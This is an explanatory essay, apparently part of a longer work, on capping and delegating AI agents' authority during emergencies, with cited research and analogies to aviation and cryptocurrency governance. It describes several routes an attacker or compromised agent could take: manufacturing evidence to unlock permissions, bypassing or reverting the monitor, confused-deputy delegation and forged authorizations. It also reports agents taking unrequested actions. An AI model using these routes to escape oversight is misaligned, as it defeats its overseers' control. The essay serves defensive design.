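Zhang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that good performance should never raise the ceiling on an agent's authority. An agent that diagnoses faults well may be no better than others at resisting prompt injection. The agent also produces much of the evidence about its own performance, by running tests and completing tasks in the same session in which it seeks more authority. If good performance could earn more authority, an attacker who controls the agent could have it perform well until it gains the permission the attacker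 wants.

Their answer is an authority ceiling, the largest set of effects an agent may ever cause under a grant. The system's owner fixes the ceiling beforehand, and nothing that happens during the session can raise it. Active authority, the part of the ceiling that the agent may use at the moment, can shrink freely and can grow when evidence supports it. If B is the ceiling, then

active authority = proposed authority ∩ B

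where the symbol ∩ means that only effects in both sets remain.

Suppose the shop's engineers write an emergency ceiling that allows the deployment agent to restart services and revert the last deployment, but not to delete data or change access rights. If the agent then convinces the coordinator that it must restart the checkout service and delete the damaged orders, its active authority will include the restart but not the deletion, however sure the coordinator is. The ceiling also excludes the write access that the agent requested in the checkout incident, because that access would let it delete orders.

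### The non-amplification theorem

A separate program, the monitor, enforces the ceiling by checking each action before it happens. Let Req(a) be the set of effects that the monitor finds in the request for action a, and Eff(a) the set of effects that the action really causes. Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent cannot cause a protected effect outside the ceilings its user issued, however its memory, tools or instructions change, if four assumptions hold:

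1. Every protected effect has to pass through the monitor.
2. No action causes an effect that was missing from the request the monitor checked.
3. All active authority, including authority that one agent has passed to another, lies within a ceiling the user issued.
4. The agent cannot change the monitor.

The proof follows a single action through these conditions. By the second assumption, everything the action causes was in its request. The monitor admits the action only if the request lies within the agent's active authority, P, and by the third assumption P lies within the ceiling. In symbols,

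Eff(a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The first assumption extends the result to every protected effect, since none can occur without the monitor's approval, and the fourth ensures that the monitor really applied the rule. The proof doesn't mention evidence of competence, so it holds even if an attacker fabricated all of it.

The proof is short, but making its assumptions true is difficult. The first assumption fails if the deployment agent finds the database password in a configuration file, because it can then connect to the database directly and delete orders without going through the monitor. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) consider a similar assumption the most demanding in their design, because tools may hold credentials that nobody has counted.

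The second assumption fails if an action does more than its name suggests. For example, reverting a deployment may run a script that restores the database's earlier layout, and that script may delete the fields the new release added. The monitor would allow the revert because that request is permitted, and the shop would lose data. Zhang and Zhang give an example in which the monitor's information is out of date. An agent is allowed to run tests on its own computer but not to use the network. Someone adds a network tool without updating the monitor, and the agent sets the test program to send its output through that tool. The monitor still classifies the request as a local test and allows it. The agent can repeat this indefinitely, so the number of forbidden effects is unbounded.

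Without the third assumption, the deployment agent could start a helper agent that inherits wider permissions from the computer it runs on. The fourth assumption needs particular care in this shop because the deployment agent installs and restores software. If the monitor is part of the last deployment, the agent could revert to an older monitor that lacks the latest restrictions. The engineers should install the monitor by a route the agent cannot use.

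### Evidence that an agent can produce for itself

The shop could give the deployment agent its emergency powers in steps. At first the agent may only revert the last deployment. If that doesn't help, it may restart the checkout service and, if that doesn't help either, the database server.

These steps are sensible for an honest agent but do not reduce the authority an attacker can eventually gain. The attacker has the agent break the checkout in a way that neither of the first two remedies can fix, try both, and truthfully report that they failed. Each power lets the agent produce the evidence it needs to get the next. Zhang and Zhang calculate the limit on such an agent by starting with its initial authority, adding everything it could unlock by using that authority, and repeating until there is nothing new to add. When the agent can produce all the evidence that the rule requires, this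 process ends at the full ceiling, B. The rule then guarantees only that the agent will not exceed B, however little authority it starts with.

A tighter guarantee requires evidence that the agent cannot produce. Zhang and Zhang's examples include a person's countersignature, an attestation from outside the session and an evaluation that the agent cannot run on itself. If restarting the database server required an engineer's signature, nothing the agent did could give it the power to do so without that signature.

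Even when evidence comes from an independent source, the engineers have to check whether the agent can cause it as well as whether the agent can forge it. The deployment agent cannot falsify the payment provider's count of completed payments, but it can lower the count by breaking the checkout. A rule that grants the agent more power when payments fall would therefore leave the guarantee at B.

Weaker evidence is still useful below the ceiling. It can keep an overconfident agent from holding powers it would probably misuse, and an error in the evidence rule cannot raise the agent's authority above the ceiling. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes using a confidence estimate to help decide whether an agent proceeds, asks for help or stops. Under a fixed ceiling, an agent that inflated this estimate could gain permitted powers too early but not forbidden ones.

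Zhang and Zhang object to schemes that remove an agent's last restriction once it has performed well for long enough. The highest stage that the agent can reach through its own conduct determines what such a scheme can guarantee, even while the agent is still at the lowest stage. They have not measured how often real systems have this weakness.

### What a successful false expert can still do

If the coordinator accepts a false diagnosis and gives the deployment agent all the authority the ceiling allows, the agent still cannot delete orders or give an outsider access to the database. But if a restart takes one minute, the agent can keep the checkout down half the time by restarting it every two minutes. A restart may also erase information in memory that the engineers need to find the real cause. And if the last release repaired a security flaw, reverting it brings the flaw back, as in one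 of Pasquini and colleagues' attacks.

The engineers can reduce these harms by allowing only one restart per service in each incident and by marking security releases that no agent may revert. Harm that arises only from a combination of steps is harder to rule out.

Suppose that whenever the payment service restarts, it resends every payment it cannot match to an order. Under the new release it can match them all, so a restart is harmless. The earlier release cannot read orders in the new format, but reverting to it does not resend any payments by itself. If the agent reverts the release and then restarts the service, the shop charges every customer with a new-format order a second time, even though the agent has deleted nothing and changed nobody's access rights.

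Zhang and Zhang describe a related problem, compositional drift, as the main open problem in their model. In their example, an agent adds a permitted piece of software and makes a permitted configuration change, and the two together open a network connection. The theorem also doesn't cover the flow of information between permitted effects, so an agent allowed to read a secret and send messages can leak the secret without exceeding the ceiling.

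Harmful combinations are easier to find when the ceiling allows only a few remedies. Five remedies form 20 ordered pairs, which the engineers could test on a copy of the shop's systems, while fifty form 2,450. Harmful sequences may also have more than two steps.

### How limits pass from one agent to another

A ceiling on one agent achieves little if that agent can hand its work to another with wider authority. Zhang and Zhang therefore require attenuation, which means an agent may pass on only the part of its own authority that the subtask needs. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) applies this rule to whole chains of agents, so the last agent may hold only permissions that were granted at every step.

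For example, the coordinator may allow the deployment agent to revert the release and restart the checkout and payment services. The deployment agent then asks a helper to restart the checkout service and the database server. The helper can restart only the checkout service, because the deployment agent cannot pass on a permission it doesn't have. Khan and Syed's design also prevents an agent from combining permissions from separate chains. If a monitoring system reports that an attacker has compromised the deployment agent, the design can immediately reduce the helper's active authority, even while the helper's credentials are still valid.

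An agent can also get around its ceiling by using another agent's permissions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this, which researchers first studied in other computer systems. In a confused deputy attack, a program that lacks a permission gets a program that has it to act on its behalf. In collusion, two programs combine their permissions to do something neither could do alone. The paper's defence, SEAgent, tracks how information moves between agents and tools and blocks forbidden paths. It stopped every attack in the paper's benchmarks, but it assumes that the tools themselves are trustworthy.

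In the shop, the deployment agent might tell the database agent to delete all orders in the old format. If the database agent treats this as a delegated task, the intersection rule blocks the deletion, because the deployment agent can't delegate a permission it doesn't have. If the database agent instead accepts the diagnosis and acts on its own authority, the deployment agent's ceiling doesn't prevent the deletion. Every agent that others might persuade therefore needs its own emergency ceiling. The monitor also has to record on whose behalf an agent is acting, without relying on the agent's own account.

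*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tested whether limits on authority still hold when agents delegate in a chain. The test used Agent2Agent, a protocol agents use to exchange messages and tasks. In a simulated medical claim, a patient's agent passed authority to a hospital's agent, which sent the claim on to an insurer's agent. The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including impersonation, altered amounts and reuse of old approvals.

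The successful attack took the authority that the patient's agent had passed on and added permission to approve reimbursements. The checking program confirmed that the right agents appeared in the right order, but it did not enforce attenuation, because it never compared each agent's permissions with those of the agent before it. The researchers tested this program in isolation, so the result does not show that an outsider without the system's secret key could have carried out the attack on the complete system.

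In a separate experiment, the hospital's dishonest agent had the key that all the agents shared for protecting authorizations. It raised the maximum payment from 120 to 9,000 euros and computed a new valid code, and the changed authorization passed every check. The code proved that somebody with the key had made the authorization, but not that the amount was unchanged. Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the originator's signature on the authorization along the whole chain, or using credentials whose permissions each holder can only narrow. Their existing checks took a median of about 5 milliseconds, not counting network delays, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle to adding either one.

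### Closed lists of remedies

A designer can limit an agent's authority by letting it choose from a short list of remedies and giving it no way to write its own commands. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built this way for responding to security alerts. The language model can propose blocking a network address, stopping a process, quarantining or deleting a file, disabling a user, or running a script that the system's manager has prepared. It supplies the target, such as an address, and ordinary software inserts the target into a fixed command. The software then checks the target's format and scans the finished command for dangerous text.

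A closed list of remedies helps with the theorem's second assumption, because engineers can study in advance what each fixed command does. It also makes it much harder for planted text to turn into a new command. But an attacker can still influence the choice of remedy and target. The format check described for a network address would accept the payment provider's address as readily as an attacker's, and blocking the provider's address would stop every sale. A closed list can also contain unsafe remedies. This one includes deleting files and disabling users, which the shop's ceiling excludes.

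In a live test, Koutidis and colleagues fed the system 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and the model proposed 41 actions. Thirty-six were correct proposals to block the address behind a password-guessing attack. One proposed stopping a process but named the wrong kind of target, so the format check would have rejected it. The other four proposed blocking an address in response to the misuse of a genuine account, although the intended remedy was to disable the account. The list limited the model to known actions but did not stop it from choosing the wrong one. All 41 actions needed a person's approval and the system carried out none of them, so the test shows what the model would choose but not how the remedies would have worked.

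The system also uses a second set of language-model checks to filter planted instructions. This filter caught 94.5% of 200 hostile inputs, compared with 25% for the model alone, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. The hostile inputs came from collections of prompts that openly ask for harmful behaviour. A false diagnosis that reads like an ordinary log entry may be harder to catch, as it was for the filters that Pasquini and colleagues tested. The closed list would still limit the result if the filter failed.

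### Privilege budgets

Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible limit. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can borrow others from an envelope that its owner has set. The envelope corresponds to B. The organization also forbids certain combinations, which no budget can buy. Each loan has an expiry time, and the agent pays for every minute it holds the permission:

cost per minute = s × (sum of h × w over the borrowed permissions)

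The weight w reflects the power of a permission. In the paper's example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, and h rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The budget refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. If the budget runs out, the agent loses everything it has borrowed and returns to its baseline.

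The budget limits the total authority an agent can borrow. With a full budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 units a minute, an agent can spend at most 900 units in an hour unless the owner adds more. Even at the lowest prices, that covers no more than five write permissions held for the whole hour. The limit holds even if the agent ignores the prices, as long as the program that keeps the budget controls every credential.

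A budget limits how long an agent is exposed to temptation or attack, but it doesn't limit how much harm the agent can do in that time. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend either forbidding any power whose misuse nobody can undo or requiring separate approval each time an agent uses it.

The main combination of permissions that Parkinson and colleagues forbid is reading untrusted text, reading sensitive data, and being able to send data out or change a system's state. An agent that has had any two in a session cannot acquire the third, even after it gives up the earlier permissions, because what it read may still be in its memory. In a simulated attack, a coding agent read planted instructions to collect private code and publish it. The agent borrowed access to eight private repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before the budget ran out. The rule on combinations blocked both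 of its attempts to publish. The parameters were illustrative, and Parkinson and colleagues credit the rule, not the budget, with preventing the leak.

The same rule could block the deployment agent's request in the checkout incident. The agent has read the error log, which contains text from outsiders, and write access would let it change the orders table, which contains customers' details. If the shop labels these permissions correctly, the agent cannot combine outsiders' text, customers' details and write access. But the rule would also block an honest repair, and it would not prevent the double charges, since nobody had listed the combination that caused them as dangerous.

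For the shop, a closed list suits restarts and reverts, which the engineers can test before an outage. A budget suits investigation, where an agent may need to read several systems but nobody can predict which ones. However, an attacker can make the agent waste its budget before a real outage, leaving it unable to help.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a system has too much authority and too little evidence. Two of these airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people (Laris, Aratani and Duncan, 2020, *FAA lifts ban on Boeing 737 Max after deadly crashes*). In both accidents, a program called MCAS activated repeatedly and pushed the nose down (Congressional Research Service, *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*).

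MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It is meant to make the controls feel heavier when the aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is unusually high. The original version relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. After the first crash, the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2018), warned that a false reading could make the system push the nose down for up to 10 seconds at a time.

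MCAS moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount each time, but the total movement had no safe limit. The FAA (2020) found that MCAS could reset whenever a pilot used an electric switch to adjust the stabilizer and then released it. If the false reading continued, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later, regardless of how far it had already moved. After several rounds, the pilots could no longer counter the effect with the elevator, which they control with the column. The table compares the changes required by the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) with possible rules for the shop.

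| Original MCAS | Required from 2020 | Similar rule for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor could activate it | Both sensors must support activation, and a lasting difference of more than 5.5 degrees turns it off for the rest of the flight | Require two independent sources before granting authority |
| It could activate again and again on the same false reading | One activation for each high-angle event | Allow one restart per service in each incident |
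| Repeated movements could exceed the pilots' control | The stabilizer must stop where pilots can still control pitch with the column alone | Allow only changes that the engineers can still reverse |

The limit on each MCAS action did not limit their combined effect. The 2020 rule limits the result by requiring MCAS to leave the pilots enough control, whatever caused it to activate. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* argues that only a small change to MCAS was needed to make a false activation harmless, and treats the second sensor as added protection. If so, better sensor data was not the only way to make the system safe. The comparison with AI agents is limited because MCAS was a fixed program reacting to a faulty sensor, while an attacker can look for gaps in the new rules.

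### When the right remedy lies above the ceiling

The deployment agent may be telling the truth. If its diagnosis is right and the outage can't be fixed by reverting or restarting, only by a repair that requires write access, the ceiling prolongs the outage. The shop lets authority move to an expert for unforeseen situations like this one.

This is a real drawback, and Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for avoiding it. A ceiling low enough to give much protection also interrupts useful work. Koutidis and colleagues likewise concede that patching software or rolling back a configuration would require a longer list or a person's approval. Their list would therefore not include reverting a deployment, one of the two remedies the shop permits.

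How much harm a strict ceiling does depends on whether the system is safe without the remedy it blocks. When critics objected that the new MCAS could switch itself off in flight, the FAA replied that the aircraft could still fly and land safely without it, so MCAS did not have to remain available after a failure. A system that must work at all times would need a backup. By the same reasoning, the shop can accept a strict ceiling if the worst result of refusing a repair is lost sales. Where delay could kill someone, refusing is not safe, and the designers would have to provide another way to get the remedy.

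The shop can roughly estimate whether the ceiling is worth having. Suppose that in 20 of 100 outages the right repair needs more authority than the ceiling allows, and that the shop loses 10 units each time it waits for an engineer. The ceiling then causes a loss of 200 units. If a false expert with write access would cause a loss of 90 units, the ceiling is worth having once it prevents three such losses in the 100 outages. If the threat is rarer or engineers take longer to respond, the engineers might do better to raise the ceiling.

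They can also reduce the conflict by adding a safer form of the missing remedy. The deployment agent could repair a copy of the orders table while the original stays unchanged, and the database agent could compare the two before anyone switches the checkout to the copy. The deployment agent would need to read customers' details to make the repair, so the shop should hide the fields that the repair does not use. The database agent could also make the repair under its own ceiling, after investigating the problem itself. For anything else, a person can issue a new grant, but the agent has to wait for it.

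Engineers can revise the ceiling after an incident, when they know whether the refused repair would have worked. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a similar review when an agent keeps borrowing the same permission, but they warn that frequent need does not show that permanent access is safe. Ceilings may more often be too high than too low. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held.

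## Who approves the handover, how long it lasts and how it ends

A ceiling on a grant of authority limits what a false expert can do with it, but does not stop an agent from approving its own request or keeping its emergency powers after an outage ends.

The shop can run a handover as a seven-step procedure. Suppose the deployment agent asks for permission to repair a copy of the orders table and switch the checkout to that copy, which is more than its ceiling allows.

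| Step | In the shop | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent names the exact repair and attaches its evidence | The approver has to guess how much access the repair needs |
| Approval | An engineer who gains nothing from the grant signs it | The claimant can approve its own claim |
| Grant for one incident | The permission covers this repair in this outage | The agent can save the permission for another day |
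| Reversible steps first | The agent works on the copy and leaves the original alone | A wrong diagnosis destroys the only good data |
| Expiry | The permission ends after 15 minutes | The agent keeps the permission until somebody remembers to remove it |
| Return | The coordinator tells every agent that the database agent is in charge of the table again | Two agents change the same table at once |
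| Review | Engineers compare the diagnosis with the confirmed cause | The same false claim works in the next outage |

It also matters that approval comes before the action. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw in early versions of the coding agent Claude Code, which could run a project's code before the user had said whether to trust the project.

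Agents' actions are becoming easier to undo. One system in Rashidi's survey groups an agent's actions into units that can be undone, and its designers report that every rollback in their tests succeeded. Another, DeltaBox, saves and restores an agent's working state in a few milliseconds by recording only what has changed. But neither can take back a payment, an email or a customer record that somebody has already copied. The shop should therefore treat reading customers' details as irreversible, although it changes nothing in the database.

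### An approver with nothing to gain

The Roman Republic separated the decision to grant emergency power from its use. The Senate usually called for a dictator, one of the two consuls named him, and the dictator took command for at most six months, usually for one specified task. This separation lasted only while the dictator could not coerce those who appointed him. Sulla, whose army had taken Rome, became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC.

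The deployment agent installs the shop's software, so it must not be able to change the monitor or the program that checks approvals.

An approver can also have a stake in the decision without receiving any new powers. If the shop judges the coordinator by how quickly the checkout is working again, the coordinator gains from granting authority to any agent that promises a quick repair. An engineer whose bonus depends on uptime has the same incentive. The approver should be judged on wrong grants as well as delays.

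### The Beanstalk theft

Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency project, lost its users' money in April 2022 because its emergency procedure lacked a safeguard that its ordinary procedure had. Depositors voted on proposals, and software carried out the results. According to Immunefi's *Hack Analysis*, the software ordinarily carried out a proposal only after voting had closed, but the emergency procedure allowed a vote and its execution in the same transaction.

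*Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the emergency procedure required a 24-hour wait and about two-thirds of the votes. The attacker submitted a proposal that pointed to a program not yet published, so nobody could read the code during those 24 hours. The attacker then borrowed about $1 billion through a flash loan, which a borrower receives and repays within one transaction, and used it to buy roughly 80% of the voting power. In that same transaction, the attacker voted, carried out the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loan.

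*SoK* (2024), a review of attacks on organizations of this kind, estimates that the Beanstalk attack caused about $182 million in damage and earned the attacker about $76 million. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) reports that about $77 million was stolen from users, excluding Beanstalk's own currency. The developers shut off voting and paused the whole system only after the attacker had taken the money.

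Borrowed votes would have been useless under the ordinary procedure, because a flash loan cannot last until voting closes. The designers of the emergency procedure removed the delay that made votes meaningful, presumably to save time. The waiting period they kept did little good, because voters had time to review a proposal but weren't shown what it would do.

Beanstalk's *Governance Proposals*, which sets out the rules after the relaunch, keeps the 24 hours and the two-thirds majority but puts a committee of key holders between the vote and its execution. The shop could apply the same lesson by requiring the deployment agent to submit the full repair script with its request. The engineer would approve only that script, and a program would block anything else from running.

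### Break-glass access for agents

Break-glass access, like emergency access to medical records, grants extra permissions under a separate approval and audit process. It is named after the glass people break to reach a fire alarm. Many companies provide it by keeping a few powerful accounts ready at all times, so an attacker could steal one even when there is no emergency.

*The Data Enclave Advantage* (Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson, 2025), a company white paper, recommends emergency accounts that hold no permissions of their own and can only request them. Several people must approve each request, the access ends automatically after a short time, and its use immediately alerts the security team. The white paper blames a breach at Microsoft on the older kind of emergency account. But it describes the attacker using an old test account that had accumulated privileges, so the breach is better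 evidence against forgotten permissions than against emergency accounts.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) adapts break-glass access to AI agents. In this design, no agent holds credentials that can change the company's live systems. An agent proposes an action, and a separate service approves it by signing a certificate for that action alone. A program called the broker then checks that the request matches the certificate, that nobody has cancelled the approval and that the system has not changed too much since. If all three checks pass, the broker creates a temporary credential, carries out the action and signs a record of it.

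In an emergency, a human operator can sign an override. The broker checks the signature and whether the emergency policy allows the action, then raises an alert and adds a permanent entry to its log. The agents never have access to the emergency credentials, so even a false expert that had fully convinced the shop's coordinator could not use the coordinator to sign an override.

The claimant would instead have to convince an engineer, who would be working under pressure and might be relying on the agent's own report. Although He and Yu list administrators among the people who might attempt a malicious override, they mention only one operator's signature. Bistolfi and colleagues recommend several approvers, which would be safer but slower to arrange at night.

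In tests of nine kinds of attack and fault, such as reused certificates and altered requests, the broker blocked all 1,000 cases of each. Neither the tests nor the security proof covered emergency overrides, so this part of the design has the least evidence behind it. Yet an outage could make many requests depend on overrides. At its strictest setting, the broker rejects a request if anything relevant has changed since the approval, and things change constantly during an outage. It also rejects every request if it can't reach the service that lists cancelled approvals. Legitimate repairs might then need an override.

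### Permissions that outlive their task

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies temporary permissions that outlast the subtask that justified them. In the main example, a coding agent must add a time limit to one file and then carry the change into a second. It starts with access to the first file only. When it requests access to the second, a program called PORTICO checks the request against rules written before the task began and issues a temporary permission. PORTICO withdraws the permission once the tests pass.

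Afterwards, the agent tried ten times to reuse closed permissions, and PORTICO refused every attempt. A comparison system that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them allowed all ten. This result follows almost directly from the design, so it confirms that the mechanism works but does not show how often agents misuse leftover permissions. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, which suggests that agents can go beyond their task even without an attacker.

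In PORTICO, an agent cannot grant, extend or end a permission just by saying so. A permission ends when a trusted event occurs, such as a test result from a process that PORTICO started, or when a person revokes it. If the agent writes that the subtask is complete, PORTICO records the statement but does not act on it. The shop needs the same rule, because an attacker would not announce that it had finished.

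The shop could end the deployment agent's grant when the payment provider's count of completed payments returns to normal. If that were the only limit, an attacker could prolong the grant by keeping the checkout broken, so the grant also needs a time limit. The temporary credentials in He and Yu's system last 60 seconds on Kubernetes and 900 seconds on Amazon's cloud, the shortest period Amazon allows. Their broker can also cancel unused approvals, which took at most 5.2 seconds in tests. Cancelling an approval does not revoke a credential the broker has already issued, so someone who stole an Amazon credential one minute after it was issued could use it, within its limits, for another 14 minutes.

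Expiry can also do harm. If a permission lapses when only half the orders are in the new format, the agent may leave the table in a worse state than before. The time limit should therefore prevent new changes but let the database finish or undo the one in progress.

### Renewal and return

A genuine repair may take more than 15 minutes, but easy renewal would make a temporary grant permanent. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* finds this problem in modern constitutions, which set out who can declare an emergency and how, but include too little on how it ends. In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed making each renewal harder than the last. A simple majority of the legislature could sustain emergency powers for about two months. Extending them would then take 60%, later 70% and finally 80%, at which point just over a fifth of legislators could end the emergency.

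It also makes sense to require more for each renewal because a problem that persists through the grant is evidence against the agent's diagnosis. Suppose the engineer approved the repair because the diagnosis had a 0.9 probability of being right, and that a repair gets the checkout working within 15 minutes 80% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. If orders are still failing when the grant expires, the probability that the diagnosis is right has dropped to about 0.65. The original evidence is no longer enough to justify a renewal, so the agent should have to supply new evidence.

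When the grant ends, the other agents need to know who is in charge. The US Incident Command System, which fire services and other agencies use to manage emergencies, has a formal procedure for transferring command. The outgoing commander briefs the incoming one, they agree on a time for the change, and everyone working on the incident is notified of it. *Transfer of Command (Continued)*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, says that responders must clearly state and record the transfer and should hold the briefing face to face whenever possible. The first commander may stay on as part of a joint command.

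The shop could use this procedure when the deployment agent takes over the table and again when it gives the table back. Without the announcement, the database agent might restore old records while the deployment agent was still converting them. But the human procedure relies on the outgoing commander's report of the situation, and a false expert would write a false report. The database agent should instead work from the signed records of what the deployment agent did, and look for anything left behind, such as a new account, a scheduled job or a helper agent that is still running.

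### Refusing a true expert

Every extra check also turns away some agents that are right. Suppose the coordinator receives 100 requests for authority, 39 of them from agents with a correct diagnosis. Each check passes 90% of those agents and 40% of the others, and the results of the checks are independent. A correct repair gains 10. The last two columns give the total result when a wrong repair loses 90 and when it loses 10.

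| Checks | True experts refused | False experts accepted | Result if a wrong repair loses 90 | Result if a wrong repair loses 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 24 | −1,845 | 107 |
| 3 | 11 | 4 | −67 | 245 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.2 | 185 | 205 |
| 9 | 24 | 0.02 | 150 | 151 |

Three checks are best when the loss is 10, and six are best when it is 90, even though six checks turn away nearly half of the true experts. Going from six checks to nine makes the shop worse off in both cases because hardly any false experts are left to catch, though a designer who counts only successful attacks would still choose nine.

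A decider's refusal can also leave a genuine claimant with no way to succeed. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks testing AI agents that had their own email accounts and computers. One researcher, posing as the owner of two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, emailed them that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. He asked them to stop listening to the impostor, and both refused.

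The researcher then offered a photograph and answers to personal questions as proof, but the agents rejected them. One replied, "If I accept those, I'm letting you define what counts as proof." The objection was sensible and the claim was false, but the agents would also have refused a real owner who had lost the accounts. One agent listed a real takeover among three possibilities but examined none of them. Instead, the agents messaged the supposedly stolen account to ask whether it was genuine, and they accepted the answer. They then treated their agreement as confirmation, although both had relied on that same account.

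This was a claim of identity, but the same problem can arise with a claim of expertise. If the coordinator rejects every test the deployment agent proposes and has none of its own, the agent cannot prove its diagnosis even when it is correct. The engineers should decide in advance what would count as proof and which independent party could check it.

People have died after decision-makers demanded proof that those giving a correct warning did not have. On the evening before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the maker of its booster rockets, advised against launching. They feared the cold would stop the boosters' rubber seals from working and wanted to wait for at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. NASA managers objected that the data did not establish that cold would make the seals fail, since gas had also leaked past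 a seal on a warm day. Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. A seal failed the next morning, and all seven people on board died. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that he and his colleagues had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe.

The evidence was incomplete, as the managers said, but the engineers were asking only for a delay, which needs much less evidence than a launch.

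### Halting on a bare claim

This suggests a rule between trusting every claimant and demanding proof from all of them. Under this rule, any agent may halt or slow an action on an unsupported claim, but no agent may start a drastic action on one. The sailor who can suspend flight operations on an aircraft carrier works under such a rule. In the shop, suppose a needless halt loses 2 units and a justified one prevents a loss of 90. The handover formula then gives a threshold of 2/92, or about 0.02. An unsupported claim, at 0.39, is far above that threshold and so justifies a halt.

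After an attack in July 2024, Compound, another cryptocurrency project run by votes, adopted a similar asymmetry. Its voters appointed someone with the power to veto proposals. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes how the attackers lost two votes on their proposal and won the third. Opponents did not vote the third time, probably because they expected the proposal to fail again, and the attackers cast their votes in the last 34 minutes. The paper argues that the attack would probably have failed if Compound had accepted only votes against a proposal at the end of the voting period.

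The shop could likewise refuse late additions to a repair but accept objections until the work starts. It should also limit how often an agent can resubmit a rejected request, since an approver may examine the third version less carefully than the first.

### How a false claimant could abuse a halt

An attacker can keep the checkout down without write access if it can keep halting the repair. The deployment agent could object to each of the database agent's repair attempts by claiming to have found deeper damage. It could also halt the security agent's suspension of a stolen account, which would give the thief time to copy more records.

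A request to stop can be a way to take power. The email in *Agents of Chaos* asked the agents to stop listening to their owner, who would have lost control of them if they had complied. The shop should therefore define a halt as a delay to a change that has not yet taken effect. A halt should not be able to remove anyone's authority, switch off monitoring, shut down a running service or block the withdrawal of a permission.

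The engineers can also limit each agent to one halt of five minutes per incident. At the shop's usual 40 orders a minute, one compromised agent could delay or prevent about 200 orders. If planted text misled all four specialists and they halted the repair one after another, the total would rise to about 800. The shop can recover from losses of this size more easily than from a corrupted table.

A short limit would not have been enough for the *Challenger* engineers, who needed the weather to change. When a halt runs out, the repair should therefore resume only after an engineer has read the objection and recorded a reason for going ahead. If the objection has some support, the engineer should extend the halt instead. An attacker could use this to take up the engineer's time, but only once per incident for each agent it controls.

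Like a strict ceiling, the rule assumes that waiting is safer than acting. If the pending action is suspending a thief's account, waiting can do more harm. Engineers have to decide before any incident, for each action, whether waiting or acting is the safe default.

Carrier crews do not penalize a sailor for a needless halt, because a penalty would discourage future warnings. The shop can do the same as long as the limit on halts is in place. Without that limit, the shop would have to punish false alarms to prevent abuse, and an honest agent with a weak but correct suspicion would have a reason not to report it.
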